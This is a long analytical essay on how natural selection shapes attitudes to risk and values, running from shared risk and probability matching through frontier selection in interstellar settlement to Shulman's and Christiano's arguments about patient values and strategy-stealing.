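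The effect of a shared risk also depends on how suddenly it strikes. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes environmental changes that alter birth and death rates from natural disasters that cut the population at once. Suppose a type loses an average of 0.5% of its members a month. If it loses 1% in half of all months, its growth slows by 0.50 percentage points a month, almost exactly as much as if each member faced the risk separately. If it instead loses half its members in one month out of a hundred, its growth slows by 0.69 points. Aversion to shared risk therefore matters mainly for large, sudden losses.

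### Why a type may mix its behaviour

When all members of a type would otherwise fail together, the type can avoid dying out if some of them do something different. Robson describes an example from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan in which half of all winters are snowy. In the extreme case, animals that turn white in autumn survive only snowy winters, and those that stay dark survive only clear ones. A type that always turns white or always stays dark eventually dies out. If each animal turns white with probability one half, half the type survives every winter.

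Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, build a general theory of such choices. In their example, action *a* gives three offspring in the 60% of generations when conditions are good, and none otherwise. Action *b* gives three offspring when *a* gives none. Someone who always chooses *a* has more offspring on average than anyone else, but the first bad generation wipes out a type whose members all do so. If members choose *a* with probability f, the type's long-run growth rate is

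$$0.6\,\ln(3f) + 0.4\,\ln\big(3(1-f)\big)$$

which is highest at f = 0.6. The winning type multiplies by about 1.53 a generation, although 40% of its members choose the action that is worse for them on average.

People do something similar in the laboratory when they repeatedly guess the outcome of a biased coin. Many choose heads about as often as it comes up, although they would be right more often if they always chose the more likely side. Brennan and Lo propose that this habit, called probability matching, evolved because it protected populations from shared disasters.

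They also show that exact matching is a special case. If the wrong action still gives one offspring, the best value of f in their example is 0.7. If it gives two, everyone should choose *a*. This helps their theory explain why people match probabilities in some experiments and not in others, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody knows how many fewer offspring our ancestors had when they chose wrongly. People who look for patterns in random sequences would also vary their guesses, whether or not their ancestors faced shared risks.

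Mixing can give a type a much higher long-run survival rate than protecting every member. In Theodore Bergstrom's example, which Robson also describes, squirrels risk death while gathering nuts. Those that gather enough for a long winter have a 50% chance of surviving the autumn. Those that gather only enough for a short winter have a 75% chance, but die if the winter is long. If one winter in a hundred is long, only 3% of the winning type prepare for it. The type's long-run survival rate is 71% a year, against 50% for a type whose members all prepare, even though more than 98% of the winning type die in a year with a long winter.

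If each member's risk is separate, this kind of mixing has no benefit, and all members should take the action with the highest expected number of offspring. Brennan and Lo conclude that selection produces individuals who act in their own reproductive interest when risks are separate, but may produce apparently irrational individuals when risks are shared.

Selection also favours taking a shared risk only when its average payoff is sufficiently higher than the safe one. A type whose members share a gamble between two and four offspring averages 3, but in the long run it grows by a factor of only 2.83 per generation, so it loses to a type with a sure 3. If the two outcomes stayed two offspring apart, they would have to average about 3.16 to keep up. Brennan and Lo compare this extra 0.16 to the extra return that investors require on risky assets.

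### Investment styles that spread by imitation

*Social contagion and the survival of diverse investment styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) applies Brennan and Lo's model to investors who pass on their approach by talking about it. Each investor lives for one period and puts everything into one of two styles, such as buying cheap shares or buying shares that have recently risen. Investors pass on a "philosophy", which is the probability of choosing one style over the other. Those who earn more pass on their philosophy to more people.

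Investors who choose the same style earn the same return, so they share its risk. Suppose the risky style multiplies money by 1.6 or 0.6 with equal chances, the safe style leaves it unchanged, and investors win converts to their philosophy in proportion to what they end up with. The risky style earns 10% on average, but a philosophy of always choosing it loses 2% of its followers a period in the long run. The philosophy that spreads fastest is to choose the risky style 42% of the time. Both styles therefore survive, even though one has a higher average return.

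The result changes if people pay more attention to very large gains. Hirshleifer and colleagues find that a style's variance helps it survive when the number of converts rises more than proportionally with returns. If converts rise with the square of an investor's result, the winning philosophy in the example chooses the risky style 46% of the time. Hirshleifer and colleagues also find that conformity slows the sorting, while a preference for novel ideas increases diversity and can cause bubbles.

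In the models of trading, a type gains influence only by gaining wealth. Hirshleifer and colleagues compare an investment philosophy to a virus, which can spread while harming its hosts. For example, if investors boast about their gains and keep quiet about their losses, others can take up a style that makes them poorer. So the popularity of an attitude to risk may not show how much wealth its holders have, or how long they will keep it.

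### Many copies, far apart

Hanson uses the difference between separate and shared risk to predict how interstellar settlers would behave. He assumes that each "gene" that codes for their behaviour has many copies in widely separated ships, and that accidents destroy these ships largely independently. The gene's carriers should then be nearly risk-neutral about any one ship, even if the gene makes them very cautious about its total number of copies.

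In the gamble between one and four offspring, caution disappears quickly as a type gains members whose luck is independent. A type that maximises its long-run growth rate would accept a sure 2 offspring in place of the gamble if it had one member. It would require 2.24 per member if it had two members, 2.45 if it had ten, and almost exactly 2.5 if it had a hundred.

Hanson makes an exception for risks that strike whole regions. A gamma-ray burst or an encounter with settlers from elsewhere could destroy many ships together. Having more copies in the path of the same burst doesn't make any of them safer.

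A type spread over a hundred regions could still become nearly neutral about the loss of any one of them, but only if survivors resettled the empty ones. Suppose instead that regions never exchange settlers, and that luck is shared within each region but independent between regions. Each region's population then grows by a factor of 2 per generation in the long run. A type that always grows by a factor of 2.2 will eventually outcompete this one, and being spread over a hundred regions only delays that outcome.

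### Contests that reward boldness

Competition for mates can give males a reason to take risks besides a higher average. In many species, males fight for mates and a few father most of the young. A male who comes second may then do no better than one who comes last, so selection may favour risking a terrible result for a chance of the best one.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that whether this intuition holds depends on the size of the contest. In their main model, members of a large population meet in random groups. Each member draws a score from an inherited lottery, and only the highest scorer in each group reproduces.

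In groups of two, a male's success depends on how often he beats his opponent, and taking risks can make that either more or less likely. Suppose one male always scores 1, while his rival scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1, but the steady male wins two contests out of three. If the rival instead scores 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, he still averages 1 but now wins two contests out of three.

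In larger groups, a winner probably has to beat several good scores. The lottery that gives 2.5 a third of the time drives out a steady 1 in groups of five or more. In groups of 1,000, even a lottery that gives 3 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise would drive out the steady 1, although its average is only 0.03. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, selection favours whichever lottery offers the best chance of the very highest scores, however bad its other outcomes are.

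Surprisingly, the result is weaker if the whole population competes in a single contest. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 with equal chances, and another scores 0 or 2. With thousands of competitors, somebody almost certainly scores 2, so scoring 1 rather than 0 makes no difference and neither type takes over. The bolder type reliably wins only if it can reach a score that the other type can't.

Mating among elephant seals comes close to these contests. Dekel and Scotchmer cite one sample in which only 8.8% of males bred during their lifetimes. They think it plausible that men inherited a taste for risk from ancestors who competed like this, but call their evidence indirect.

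Rewards can also depend on relative wealth. Dekel and Scotchmer summarise another 1996 paper by Robson, in which women choose men by their relative wealth. Men who want as many offspring as possible then choose very risky lotteries, if they gamble at all. Hopkins (2017) finds that poorer people about to compete with richer opponents may accept fair gambles, even though they are averse to risk in both consumption and prizes. They gamble more when the prizes are more unequal, and less when starting wealth is more unequal.

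Hopkins's result makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. A cautious person may gamble because they have no better way to win a contest, so risk-taking could be very common in a society full of contests even if selection had not favoured a taste for risk.

These cases still fit Robson's rule for separate risks, which is that the type with the most expected offspring wins. In a large contest, the number of offspring rises so steeply near the top that a bold male can expect more than a cautious one. The rule for shared risk also still applies, so if one storm drowned every bold male in the species, their success in earlier contests would not help them.

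### Firms that pay out and firms that hoard

Contests favour those who risk everything for first place, but selection can favour caution among firms that could go bankrupt. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) compare the profit-maximising firm, which pays out all reserves above a fixed ceiling and so eventually goes bankrupt, with firms that let their reserves grow.

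In the simplest version of their model, earnings average m a year with variance s. If a firm starts with reserves y and pays out a steady w a year, less than m, its chance of lasting for ever is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)\,y/s}$$

Suppose earnings average 10 a year with a standard deviation of 20, and owners discount the future at 5% a year. The best ceiling on reserves is then about 84, and the table compares firms that all start with that amount.

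| Payout rule | Chance of lasting for ever | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above 84 | 0 | 200 |
| A steady 8 a year | 57% | 134 |
| A steady 5 a year | 88% | 94 |
| Nothing | 98% | 0 |

The maximising firm lasts about 120 years on average, while the safest firm never pays its owners anything. Yet the owners in this model are risk-neutral, and the maximising firm fails because they value early payouts more than extra safety.

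If such a firm can also choose how much risk to take, its choice depends on its reserves. It behaves as if it cared only about survival when it is close to bankruptcy, but when its reserves are at their ceiling it chooses the highest average earnings, however risky they are. An observer who saw its decisions at only one level of reserves could badly misjudge its owners' attitude to risk.

Dutta and Radner show that an unusually productive firm can hoard some of its earnings and still offer investors the market return, so it can raise money without maximising profits. If new firms differ enough in their behaviour, practically all the survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximise profits, even if new maximisers keep arriving. But Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found in a different model that market selection favours profit-maximising firms.

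Dutta and Radner count firms rather than track their owners' wealth. When a maximising firm fails, its owners still have the dividends it paid them and can invest that money in other firms. A family that did this could become richer than one whose single firm lasted for ever. Dutta and Radner's result therefore shows that hoarding helps a firm to last, but not that cautious owners end up with most of the wealth.

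### Expected resources and likely survivors

When everyone shares the same risk, which type wins also depends on how winning is defined. Suppose a risk-neutral type and a cautious type start in equal numbers. In each generation, the risk-neutral type takes a gamble that gives all its members either no offspring or five each, with equal chances, because the average of 2.5 is higher than the sure 2.2 that the cautious type chooses. After 20 generations, the risk-neutral type has about a one-in-a-million chance of still existing. If it does, it has about 95 trillion descendants per founder, compared with 7 million for the cautious type. The risk-neutral type therefore makes up 93% of the expected population, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

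The risk-neutral type's expected *share* of the population is only about one in a million, because it makes up nearly the whole population in one outcome and none of it in all the others. The cautious type is therefore the better prediction of which type will exist. Expected population size matters to someone who would accept almost certain ruin for a tiny chance of an enormous gain, as a risk-neutral gambler would.

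That chance also depends on having enough room. If the land can support at most 10 million members of each type per founder, the risk-neutral type's expected population falls to fewer than ten per founder, while the cautious type still has 7 million. A limit on total resources therefore largely removes the case for risk neutrality under shared risk, even for someone who cares only about averages.

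The two readings can agree if there are many separate populations. Suppose there are 10 million islands without this limit, each with its own weather and one founder of each type. After 20 generations, gamblers would probably survive on only nine or ten islands, but they would make up most of the total population. They would lose this lead unless they resettled other islands. After 40 generations without resettlement, the chance that any island still had gamblers would be only about one in 100,000.

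## Do expansionist values displace satiable ones?

Gamblers who resettle empty islands can keep a lead they would otherwise lose. If empty territory never runs out and belongs to whoever arrives first, competition may also favour wanting territory for its own sake. People with such *expansionist* values always prefer to hold or settle more. Values are *satiable* if a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost fully. Someone who wants a comfortable life for their family, or to preserve one planet, has satiable values.

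### One survivor per site

The main model of this competition is the one Hanson published in 1998. Settlers spread outwards through mostly empty space. Their probes land at sites such as stars, build up resources there and launch more probes. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty site, so it goes to whoever lands first. Everyone has the same technology, which no longer improves. The model has four main parts:

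- R(s) is what a colony can spend on probes after s years at a site.
- C is the cost of each probe, which is higher for faster and tougher ones.
- A(x) is the number of probes a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive a flight of distance x.
- Q is the chance that a surviving probe finds its target unoccupied. It falls as a region gets congested.

A colony launches R/C probes, so the number of new colonies it can expect to found is

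$$\frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)}\times Q$$

At the leading edge nobody has arrived yet, so Q is 1. Suppose each colony there regularly founded two others. Some settlers could then aim farther, or leave earlier, and still replace themselves. They would found fewer colonies but pull ahead, and everyone else would start to find sites already taken. This can repeat until any faster strategy would leave less than one survivor per site on average. At a stable leading edge, then, an average of one probe survives out of all those launched from a site.

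In the example below, probes fly at 10% of the speed of light and half of them fail every 5 light-years. Each colony grows quickly until year 300 and slowly after that.

| Years at a site | Probes launched | Distance at which one survives | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10 light-years | 5.0% |
| 200 | 64 | 30 light-years | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1,024 | 50 light-years | 6.25% |
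| 400 | 2,048 | 55 light-years | 5.8% |

The fastest settlers stay 300 years, launch 1,024 probes and lose all but one. Other settlers might stay just as long but aim only 45 light-years away. Two of their probes would survive, so their numbers would double every generation, but they would average only 6.0% of light speed. After a million years they would be 2,500 light-years behind the fastest settlers, regardless of their numbers.

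Hanson also found that settlers would pay much more for tougher probes. If a new design halved the failure rate per light-year, a colony could reach 50 light-years with 32 probes instead of 1,024, so it could spend 32 times as much on each probe for the same total.

If colonies average one surviving successor each, some will have two or three and many will have none. If nobody changed strategy, only about 2% of colonies would still have descendants after 100 generations. The settlers at the edge are therefore the lucky few, and others from just behind keep replacing those who fail.

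### Patience that moves with the wave

Once the wave moves at a steady speed w, a colony's prospects depend only on its distance from the edge, so the value of landing at distance r from the origin at time t depends only on r − wt. In the example, a landing 50 light-years farther out and 800 years later is worth the same as a landing now. Hanson concludes that settlers have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. He suggests that this may affect their attitude to research, although his model holds technology fixed.

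The same settlers are impatient about returns that stay at a site they already occupy. A colony launches its probes when one more year of growth would only just make up for arriving a year later. Its discount rate for local returns therefore equals the site's growth rate at the time of launch. If that rate is 1% a year, a return at the same site 1,000 years later counts for about 1/22,000 as much as an equal return at launch.

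Both results agree with how natural selection works on Earth, where faster population growth favours a higher discount rate. The population at a single site grows quickly, but each colony along the moving edge only replaces itself, so there is no growth to favour discounting.

Settlers like these would not look after a place for its own sake, but they might fund projects that take a hundred thousand years to pay off.

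### How quickly the frontier sorts settlers

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson predicts that settlers near the edge will spend little on luxuries and neglect what happens to a site after the probes have left. This behavior would result from *frontier selection*, which leaves only the fastest spreaders at the leading edge of an expansion.

In the example, a colony that spends a tenth of its resources on luxuries loses its place at the frontier surprisingly fast, even though its expansion slows by only 0.6%. The slowdown occurs because the colony launches 922 probes instead of 1,024 and so has to aim about 0.8 light-years closer.

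Imagine a long, flat front that moves at speed $v_S$, with one group on it that can spread in any direction at a higher speed $v_F$. After a time t, the fast group can reach anything within $v_F t$ of its starting point, and the rest of the front has moved forward by $v_S t$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the fast group has also spread sideways along the front by

$$t\,\sqrt{v_F^2 - v_S^2}$$

With a speed advantage of 0.6%, austere settlers spread sideways along the frontier by 11% of the distance that the front advances. If settlers who buy luxuries hold a stretch of the frontier 1,000 light-years wide between austere neighbours, they lose all of it by the time the front has advanced 4,600 light-years. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across.

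However, they lose only the frontier and keep the wedge of systems they settled before their neighbours cut them off. Their holdings never shrink, although their share of all settled territory approaches zero if the expansion continues for ever.

### Behind the frontier

Most of the settled territory is far behind the edge. If settlers fill a sphere 50,000 light-years in radius, its outermost 1,000 light-years contain only 6% of the volume. Shares of total resources therefore depend more on who holds the interior than on who leads the expansion.

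In Hanson's 1998 paper, the region behind the colonization wave is nearly dead. Settlers who fall behind find many sites taken, so they stay longer at each one and launch more probes. They still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the wave and ignore any resource that supports only slow growth. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks.

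His 2008 essay adds that those who are behind will love risk. They would give up a moderate speed for a chance of a much higher one, because only a long shot could bring them back to the edge. (Competitors in large winner-take-all contests take risks for a similar reason.)

The essay also describes how the interior could be more fully settled. If a few settlers stay at each site after the others have left, they can develop it thoroughly. Even if settlers stay at only a few sites, they can later resettle the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumes that probes take so many resources that an invader would use far more than it could gain by taking a developed site, so those who stay can hold their sites indefinitely.

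The race selects only weakly against leaving people behind, because the disadvantage is tiny. Hanson therefore thinks that those who stay could have almost any aims. In his model, expansionist behaviour takes over the frontier, but satiable values could still guide most of the settled systems. The people there would all descend from settlers who had once been at or near the frontier, and whether they kept their ancestors' values would depend on how faithfully values pass down.

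Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. The assumptions require that settlers vary enough at the start, that settlement continues for enough generations, and that personalities are stable enough to last from one generation to the next.

### Toads, beetles and cress

Biologists have observed frontier selection on a smaller scale. Scientists brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane, and the toads have spread ever since. Benjamin Phillips, Richard Shine and colleagues reported in 2006 that the front had advanced about 10 kilometres a year in the first few decades and was by then advancing more than 50 kilometres a year. Toads with longer legs reached new areas first, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in long-settled areas.

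Some of the speed is inherited. When Phillips, Gregory Brown and Shine raised young toads from several populations in the same conditions, those whose parents came from the front travelled farther. Shine and his colleagues think this is partly because the fastest toads reach the front together and can breed only with one another, so their young are faster still. Toads at the front can get faster this way even if fast toads do not have more young than slow ones.

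Speed also harms the toads. About one in ten of the large toads near the front had arthritis of the spine. Fast movement does not last once the front has passed. In a 2013 study by Tom Lindström and colleagues, the first toads to reach one site moved more than twice as far in a year as toads living there a few years later. This fits Hanson's suggestion that life far behind the edge may differ from life on it.

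Toads at the front may also have moved faster because they had reached warmer or more open country. Laboratory experiments can separate evolution from such effects. Brad Ochocki and Tom Miller let bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes for ten generations. In some rows they shuffled the beetles every generation so the fastest could not gather at the front. The unshuffled beetles spread 8.9% farther. In a similar experiment with flour beetles, Christopher Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found that beetles at the edge evolved to travel farther but reproduce more slowly.

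An experiment with thale cress, a small weed, comes closest to Hanson's sites in empty space. Jennifer Williams, Bruce Kendall and Jonathan Levine grew it in rows of pots, with gaps of different lengths between them. After six generations, populations that could evolve had spread farther than those that could not, by 11% in rows without gaps and by 200% in rows with the longest gaps. Frontier selection seems to be much stronger when most seeds fail to cross the gaps.

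Expansion into new territory can favour cooperation over greed. Some yeast cells break down sugar outside the cell, where their neighbours can use it too, while others only take what their neighbours release. Manoshi Datta and colleagues found in 2013 that the sharing cells gathered at the front of a spreading population and could spread faster than the non-sharing cells, which grew poorly without them.

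Together these experiments are strong evidence that expansion sorts organisms within a few generations by how they move. Because people can travel for many reasons, the experiments do not show that expansion would also sort people by what they want.

### From speed to values

Some writers on the far future have applied Hanson's argument to values. They reason that some values motivate expansion more than others, so the agents who end up with the most resources will tend to hold the more expansionist values. This can happen within a civilisation, as its most expansionist members outgrow the others, or between civilisations, as the more expansionist ones claim more territory. These writers expect selection within a civilisation to be much stronger, unless one group fixes the civilisation's values early on.

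The geometry of the frontier suggests that distance protects slow expanders, at least until faster ones have gone around them. If two civilisations 100,000 light-years apart start to expand at the same moment, one at 6.25% of light speed and the other at 5.8%, the slower one holds 48% of the line between them when they meet. But if settlers with these two speeds share one frontier, the faster group spreads sideways by about 40% of the distance that the front advances, and soon holds the whole frontier.

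The same writers argue that concern about *causing* suffering slows expansion. Take two groups that both value happy lives, only one of which also minds suffering. Expansion creates opportunities for both good and harm, so the group that minds suffering has to weigh one against the other, and may spend time and resources on precautions. The other group can simply expand. The careful group could try to expand first and prevent suffering later, but some precautions cannot wait:

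- Settlers need a way to avoid destructive conflicts before they meet rivals.
- If they use minds that can suffer as workers or in simulations, the harm happens during the expansion.
- Their own values might change, or someone might corrupt them, before they get round to preventing anything.

Nobody has estimated how much money or time these precautions would take. In the numerical example, a colony that spends 10% of its resources on them slows by only 0.6%, the same as if it spent that amount on luxuries. A colony that delays its launch by a century slows by 7%, even though it keeps growing while it waits. Concern about suffering could also be a reason to expand, if settlers hoped to prevent suffering that others would cause.

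These arguments concern values, but competition at the frontier selects settlers only for their behavior. Carl Shulman has argued that settlers who want to fill space with flourishing people might expand almost as fast as settlers who want only to expand.

In a broader version of the argument, selection starts long before anyone leaves a planet. On this view, a civilisation's first settlers are the winners of a series of contests between species, regions, countries, companies and finally individuals, who compete for influence over the first superintelligent AI. Each winner takes most of the prize, and each contest narrows the range of values that winners can have. The values that shape different civilisations might then be more alike than we would expect from the number of possible values.

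This would not necessarily make the winners more expansionist. Proponents of the argument also expect cooperation, fairness and a concern for reputation to evolve wherever intelligent creatures depend on one another. The evidence about the later contests comes from a single example, human history, and the skills that helped a country industrialise or a company sell software may have little bearing on what its members would do with a galaxy.

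### Satiable agents in a growing economy

Satiable values can decline even when there is no frontier to expand into. In the economic models, a satiable agent is one with a very high γ. If γ is 10, doubling the agent's consumption gives it 99.8% of the extra satisfaction it could get from unlimited consumption. After that, it has little reason to postpone consumption for a higher return.

A satiable agent can be perfectly patient and still fall behind. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and an agent with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3% owns nearly everything. The interest rate is then 5%. A satiable agent with a discount rate of zero and γ = 10 raises its consumption by only 5%/10, or 0.5% a year, so its share of total consumption halves about every 46 years. Its survival index is 20%, against 5% for the other agent. As γ rises further, the satiable agent's annual spending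 approaches its entire return, and its wealth growth approaches zero.

The result is different if the agent has a definite limit, beyond which more consumption adds nothing. Its preferences then do not determine what it does with the surplus. It might give the surplus away, as an insatiable agent never would, or it might keep investing. Suppose it has a fortune of 30, earns 5% a year and needs 1 a year to live on. If it reinvests the other 0.5, its fortune after t years is

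$$20 + 10\,e^{0.05t}$$

The logarithmic agent spends 3% of its wealth a year, so a fortune of 30 grows by 2% a year. The satiable agent overtakes it after about 12 years and is nearly seven times as rich after a century. As the satiable agent's needs shrink relative to its wealth, its growth rate approaches the full 5%, the most that a purely expansionist agent could achieve with the same investments.

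Satiable agents lose wealth share if they spend their surplus and gain share if they invest it. They might invest because they fear future losses or expansionist neighbours, or for the sake of others.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that most agents would have no reason to fill a galaxy. Vallstrom cites evidence that well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, and infers that old societies would gain too little from more resources to justify the disturbance expansion would cause. This might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations although one has had plenty of time to spread.

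An agent with logarithmic utility is never satiated, because each doubling of its resources adds as much satisfaction as the one before. Expanding from one star to a galaxy of 100 billion would double its resources about 37 times. Expansion would become pointless only if the benefits leveled off much faster or the costs rose.

Vallstrom's point about geometry is a stronger reason to think satiable values could survive. Settlers take up space, so they cannot multiply exponentially for ever. Along a line, only one of each colony's offspring is ever useful, as at Hanson's leading edge. In three dimensions, if settlers spread at a constant speed, the number of sites they hold grows in proportion to the cube of time. The yearly growth rate after t years is therefore 3/t, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million.

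In the survival index, the effect of γ is proportional to the growth rate. By year one million, the satiable agent's disadvantage relative to the logarithmic one would be only 0.0027 percentage points a year, and slightly more patience, in the form of a discount rate 0.003 points lower, would outweigh it. This calculation assumes that agents can trade freely across the settled region, which is hard to imagine when a message takes thousands of years. The result also does not help satiable agents at the frontier, where territory goes to whoever arrives first.

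### Does competition favour restraint?

In the debate about extraterrestrial life, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that selection works against expansionists. In their view, civilisations devoted to territory and aggression do not last long once they invent weapons that can destroy them. Those that survive are already suited to living peacefully with others, so the societies that live long enough to settle much of the galaxy are the least likely to conquer it.

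They also thought that very long lives would discourage travel. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), they reason that a society of immortals must strictly control its population, and that interstellar flight is more dangerous than staying at home. If a taste for risk is inherited, natural selection would remove the adventurous and leave a civilisation committed to stasis.

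This second argument rests on the explicit assumption that adventurous people do not start out with more descendants than cautious ones. Expansion undermines that assumption because people who leave reach places where nobody limits their numbers. In Hanson's model, an average of only one of the probes that settlers at the leading edge launch from each site survives, yet their lineage still comes to dominate the frontier.

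In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations*, the astronomer Michael Papagiannis (1988) considers civilisations that live for one to ten million years. Because he regards moving resources between stars as unrealistic, he concludes that they could last that long only if their use of matter and energy hardly grew. At 1% growth a year, humanity's energy use would equal the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. In a 1984 article, he had predicted that only civilisations that replaced material growth with other goals would survive the crisis over limited resources, and that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

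Papagiannis is right that growth at one star must stop, but settlers do not have to send resources home. A probe needs to carry only enough to start a new colony, which then uses local resources. The limit on growth at home could even give some a reason to leave. In Hanson's model, colonies launch their probes just as local growth slows.

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, expects expansion even if most of our descendants are content to stay at home, as long as their society is competitive enough to let some of them act on other views. He points out that when imperial China gave up exploration, competing peoples in Europe took it up. He argues that even people who care only about virtual worlds would want more matter and energy to run their computers, and would want to spread out to protect themselves against local disasters.

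*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that many arguments from sustainability commit a "monocultural fallacy" by treating a whole civilisation as if all its members behaved alike. It also calculates that settling the galaxy would take less than a billion years even at the slowest pace, a small part of the galaxy's age.

The argument from self-destruction has to show more than that most aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, because a single survivor could settle more systems than all the peaceful ones combined. If 1,000 peaceful civilisations all survive but keep to one star each, and 999 of 1,000 aggressive ones destroy themselves, the remaining aggressive one would hold 99.9% of all settled systems if it settled a million stars. Its colonies might later destroy each other, but once they are far enough apart, no single disaster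 can reach them all.

Sagan and Newman agree with Hanson that a small minority could be decisive. They wrote that peacefulness must extend, with very high precision, "to every state and every individual within the civilization". They disagree with Hanson about whether a civilisation that tolerated such a minority would survive long enough to expand.

Astronomical observations offer some evidence, but it fits several explanations. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Sagan, Newman and Papagiannis could attribute this to restraint, and Vallstrom to diminishing returns. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson concludes that no civilisation has ever begun a visible expansion near us, perhaps because intelligent life almost never arises. Under his model of settlement, a wave of expansion could even have passed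 long ago and left our system untouched. If so, astronomers should eventually find a distant wall of activity and a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth.

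## Can other values keep up by expanding first and consuming later?

Settlers who spend resources on their own aims fall behind at the frontier, but they could wait to spend them until the race is over. In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race at close to full speed until they got to the most distant galaxies anyone can reach, and only then turn to creating happy lives.

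### A trillionth slower

Unlike Locust probes, Eudaimonian probes need instructions for what to do after the race. Any probe that copies itself from star to star must carry an AI, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many billions of gigabytes of data. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to that data. Most of a probe's mass is engines, fuel, shielding and machinery, and data storage is only a small fraction, so he put the loss of speed at about one part in a trillion.

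While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians fall behind by 0.01 light-years, so at close to the speed of light they would arrive about four days late. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

The instructions could also tell the probe to obey later orders, so a civilisation could launch before deciding what it wanted. If it thought for a thousand years and then sent a radio message, the message would catch up with a probe flying at 99% of light speed about 100,000 years after launch.

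### Why it matters that territory runs out

If territory were endless, even this tiny loss of speed would be decisive. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and Locust probes can fly straight through Eudaimonian space. The Locusts gain 0.01 light-years for every 10 billion light-years they travel, so beyond 10 trillion light-years they arrive first in every direction. The Eudaimonians keep an enormous region around their home, but their share of all settled territory goes to zero.

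In our universe the race stops long before that. Space is expanding, and galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, which limits how far anyone could reach. Shulman put that limit at a few billion light-years.

The next table shows how much speed the Eudaimonians can lose and still keep up if the race covers everything within 10 billion light-years. It leaves out luck and the expansion of space during the race. In the last column, Locust probes have to stop at sites along the way, so they must go around Eudaimonian territory.

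| Loss of speed | Eudaimonian share if Locusts can fly through | Eudaimonian share if Locusts must go around |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 49.96% | 50% |
| One billionth | 12.5% | 49.98% |
| One millionth | almost nothing | 49% |
| One thousandth | almost nothing | 15% |
| One hundredth | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Shulman's figure, a slowdown of one trillionth, is safe in both cases. But if Locusts can fly through, the Eudaimonians would lose most of their territory with a slowdown a thousand times larger, because over 10 billion light-years it adds up to a lag of 10 light-years, the distance between the two sides at the start. Random delays would reduce their losses by letting the slower side win some sites anyway.

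In the earlier example, a colony that spent a tenth of its resources on luxuries slowed down by 0.6%. A slowdown of that size would mean losing nearly everything in either column. The Eudaimonians can therefore keep up only if they postpone nearly all their spending.

The Eudaimonians don't have to wait until the very end to start consuming. Suppose that burning all the resources of one site would raise the chance of winning each later site by one percentage point. With a thousand sites left, this would win ten more on average, so it would be worth doing. With only fifty left, it would win half a site on average, and the Eudaimonians should keep the resources. They would waste some resources early on, as the Locusts do, but Shulman expected them to stop well before the territory ran out. He pointed out that, for the Eudaimonians, an even split without waste would be half as good as having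 the universe to themselves.

### Selection among patient aims

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied similar reasoning to competition in general. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people will not start making people happy while a rival who wants it full of copies of himself takes everything. Christiano concluded that natural selection favours patience, so the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the influence then.

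Selection then barely favors one patient group over another because of what it wants. Suppose patient people who want to help others hold 3% of all wealth, patient people who want a lasting family dynasty hold 2%, and impatient people hold the rest. If the two patient groups save and invest the same way, they end up with 60% and 40% of all wealth, whatever the impatient majority wanted.

Christiano expected the future to be more altruistic than the present because he thought most selfish wishes concern the near term. This is a guess about people, which he admitted he based mostly on academics and intellectuals. But a selfish person can also be patient, for example if they want to live for ever or be worshipped for a million years.

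Christiano also had to explain why history looks so different. Evolution gave animals direct urges to eat, fight and breed because they do not work backwards from a distant goal. Organisations also seem to expand more easily if they value expansion for its own sake. Children and new employees only partly share their predecessors' values. He expected these obstacles to shrink if people built systems that could plan towards distant goals and pass their values on intact.

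### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) stated the idea more exactly in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals unlike ours could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if the group can decide later how to use it.

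Jessica Taylor used this kind of symmetry in an earlier argument. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should have 99% of the total influence. The argument works if the total is fixed, so that whatever one side gains another loses.

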